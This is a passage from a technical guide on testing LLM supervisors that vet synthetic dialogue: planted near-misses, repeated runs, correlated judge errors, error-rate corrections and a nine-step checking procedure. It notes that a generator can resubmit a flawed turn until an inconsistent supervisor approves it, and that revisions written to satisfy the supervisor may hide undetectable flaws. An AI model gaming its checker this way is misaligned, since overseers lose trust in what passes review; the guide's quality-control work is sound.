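The method should transfer to dialogue. In the earlier counselling example, the client has usually had three glasses by bedtime, and the approved reply begins, "So the first glass marks the end of the day, and then it tends to become three." Changing "three" to "two" makes a near-miss. A harmless variant would be "The first glass closes the day, then, and it usually turns into three." People still need to check every variant, because a rewrite meant to be harmless can change the meaning. The builder should also plant contradictions with much earlier turns to find out how far back the supervisor notices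 them.

Testing a supervisor on only a few planted errors of each kind is not enough. If it accepts 6 of 50 near-misses (12%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that were planted. Natural flaws come in a different mix, so these rates are a poor basis for estimating how many flaws the dataset contains.

### Running the supervisor again

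A supervisor can give different verdicts on the same turn. Mendonça and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on their benchmark, and the standard deviation of its judgements was 0.02 for unsafe replies and 0.10 for incoherent ones. It was 0.27 for overall quality, which was rated on a five-point scale.

An inconsistent supervisor does more harm in a loop than in a single check, because the generator can resubmit a flawed turn after it is rejected. If the supervisor rejects a particular flawed turn 80% of the time, and the generator keeps returning almost the same sentence, as Chu and colleagues' villagers often did, the turn has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts.

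Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the supervisor makes every time. In *MultiVerse*, each judge assessed every case three times, and its three judgements agreed on at least 95% of cases. But on final messages, the majority verdict was right 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a single judgement.

A harder test is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts by the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those by MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. A supervisor that reads one draft at a time can be tested by reordering its criteria or rewording them without changing their meaning. If many verdicts change,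 the dataset depends on phrasing that the builder probably never thought about.

Their results also show why a new supervisor model needs its own test. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but further increases in size brought smaller and less consistent gains. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next never made a statistically significant difference. No judge was best on all four datasets.

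### Why panels with shared errors add little

A majority vote helps if the voters make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang measured this by having each judge vote several times on the same pairs and calculating the correlation between its errors, ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent, and if it is 1, every vote is wrong on the same cases. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

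In one example, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The example is an odd choice because the judge was right less than half the time, so independent votes would have made the majority vote less accurate, at about 44% with three votes and 43% with five.

A more accurate judge shows the cost of correlation better. Their model treats the chance of a correct vote as varying from case to case. If p is the judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1, the chance for each case comes from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s. For a judge with 80% accuracy, the model gives these results:

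| Votes | Independent errors | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

In the experiments, this model typically predicted panel accuracy to within one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine. Five calls to the same supervisor would therefore cost five times as much as one call and correct almost none of its errors.

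Panels of judges from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A builder who wants a second supervisor can run both on the labelled turns and count the flaws that both approve. If each misses 20% of flaws and their errors are independent, both would miss about 4%. If both miss close to 20%, the second supervisor catches almost nothing that the first doesn't.

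### Correcting for the supervisor's errors

Once a builder knows the two rates, the approval rate can give an estimate of how many drafts were sound:

true share = (observed approval + true rejection rate − 1) / (true approval rate + true rejection rate − 1)

This is the earlier equation for the approval rate, which Jain and colleagues used, solved for the share of sound drafts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If a supervisor approves 91.8% of drafts, with a true approval rate of 96% and a true rejection rate of 25%, the true share is

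(0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.21 = 80%

The result covers all the drafts the supervisor reviewed. The residual error rate among the approved turns is 16.3%, as in the earlier example.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the supervisor tells sound turns from flawed ones. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one that approves both at the same rate. Here it is only 0.21, which is why small errors in the approval rate shift the estimate so much.

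Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the two rates. Write g for the true share, T for the true approval rate and R for the true rejection rate, and suppose people have labelled m₁ sound and m₀ flawed turns. If the supervisor has judged a very large number of turns, the variance of the estimate is approximately

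[g² T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − g)² R(1 − R)/m₀] / (T + R − 1)²

The table applies this to the weaker and stronger supervisors from the earlier example. Both have a true approval rate of 96%, and 80% of the drafts are sound.

| | Weaker supervisor | Stronger supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| True rejection rate | 25% | 80% |
| Denominator | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 95% interval with 100 labels of each kind | 63–97% | 75–85% |
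| Labels of each kind needed for ±5 points | About 1,100 | About 80 |

The correction is hardly worth making for the weaker supervisor. Labelling 200 random drafts by hand, without using the supervisor, would give an interval of about 74–86%. Finding 100 flawed drafts would take about 500 random labels, and those labels alone would give a margin of error of 3.5 points. The formula is more useful when a builder can measure the two rates once and apply them to many later batches.

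Reusing the old rates for another generator is only safe if the rates stay the same. Suppose the supervisor's true rejection rate is 25% on the first generator's turns but 15% on the second's. If 80% of the second generator's drafts are sound, the formula with the old rates would put that share at 90%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger differences. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison of the two models, using the same error rates for both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. A builder comparing two generators would run the same risk if the supervisor were more lenient towards its own model family.

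Revised turns also need their own error rates. The generator wrote them to satisfy the supervisor, so any flaw left in them is more likely to be one the supervisor can't detect. This is an inference, but a modest number of labelled revisions would be enough to check it.

The labelled turns also have to resemble the data being judged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a validation set chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates and therefore the wrong correction. It also shows that false alarms can make up a large share of flags when violations are rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false.

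The correction cannot be used if the supervisor approves everything, because the true approval rate is then 100%, the true rejection rate is 0%, and the formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues' check had failed no conversations, so only human review could show how many defects there were.

### Using bounds on the supervisor's error rates

The formula uses human labels only to measure the supervisor, but the same labels also give direct evidence of how many turns are sound. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labels for both purposes in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method takes a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It then looks for the true share of sound outputs, true approval rate and true rejection rate that together make all the observed counts most likely.

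With few human labels, this search can produce implausible error rates, so Shen and colleagues restrict each rate to a range based on the labelled set. For example, if the supervisor had rejected 5 of 20 flawed turns, their default setting would limit the estimate of its true rejection rate to between 17% and 38%. The range narrows with more labels.

The restriction makes the estimate less variable but can bias it slightly if the real rate lies outside the range. On two real datasets, covering errors in labelling toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where human labels were scarce.

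If the mean squared error falls in proportion to the number of labels, these gains are worth about 10% and 43% more human labels. That is useful when the labellers are clinicians, but it won't rescue a bad supervisor. Shen and colleagues' analysis implies that, without bounds or other outside knowledge of the error rates, even unlimited verdicts can reduce the variance of a human-only estimate by at most

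(T + R − 1)² g(1 − g) / [P(1 − P)]

where P is the approval rate. This comes to 9% for the weaker supervisor in the table and 60% for the stronger one. The method also handles only yes-or-no verdicts.

### A checking procedure

A builder can combine these checks in the following order. The first two come before the main run because the problems they find can make all later results worthless.

1. **Send blatantly bad turns through the whole pipeline.** If any reach the finished data, the fault may be in the wiring, such as scores that the software never reads or a formatting error that counts as approval. The pipeline should log every draft, raw verdict, comment and fallback so that the builder can trace what happened.

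2. **Have two people label the same turns, one criterion at a time, without seeing the supervisor's verdicts.** Frequent disagreement on a criterion means that it is too vague or too subjective, and a supervisor can't reliably enforce a standard that people can't apply.

3. **Label approved and rejected turns from a trial run, and weight them back to their real proportions.** The true rejection rate exposes a lenient supervisor, and the true approval rate exposes one that is too strict. First drafts and revisions need separate rates.

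4. **Compare the true approval rate across kinds of sound turn, such as blunt and gentle or short and long.** A difference here is selection bias. With 100 sound turns of each kind, a gap between 90% and 75% has a margin of about 10 points either way, so smaller gaps need more labels.

5. **Plant near-misses and harmless variants.** Accepted near-misses reveal blind spots for rare faults, including contradictions with turns outside the supervisor's window. Rejected harmless variants reveal a supervisor that objects to anything unfamiliar.

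6. **Run the supervisor again on the same turns, first unchanged and then with reworded criteria.** The first run detects random verdicts and the second detects verdicts that depend on phrasing. If the pipeline uses a panel, the builder should also count the flaws that every member approves, which shows whether the extra members are adding anything.

7. **Keep some labelled turns out of sight while improving the supervisor's instructions, then test the final version on them.** A large drop in accuracy means that the instructions fit the examples used to write them and may not work as well on new turns.

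8. **Have people read a random sample of finished conversations from beginning to end.** They can catch faults that develop over several turns, and conversations that stop early because a message ran out of attempts. If they read human conversations alongside these, they may also notice that the synthetic ones all follow the same course.

9. **Label a fresh sample whenever the generator, the supervisor's model or the criteria change.** This detects error rates that no longer apply, before the builder uses them to correct another batch.
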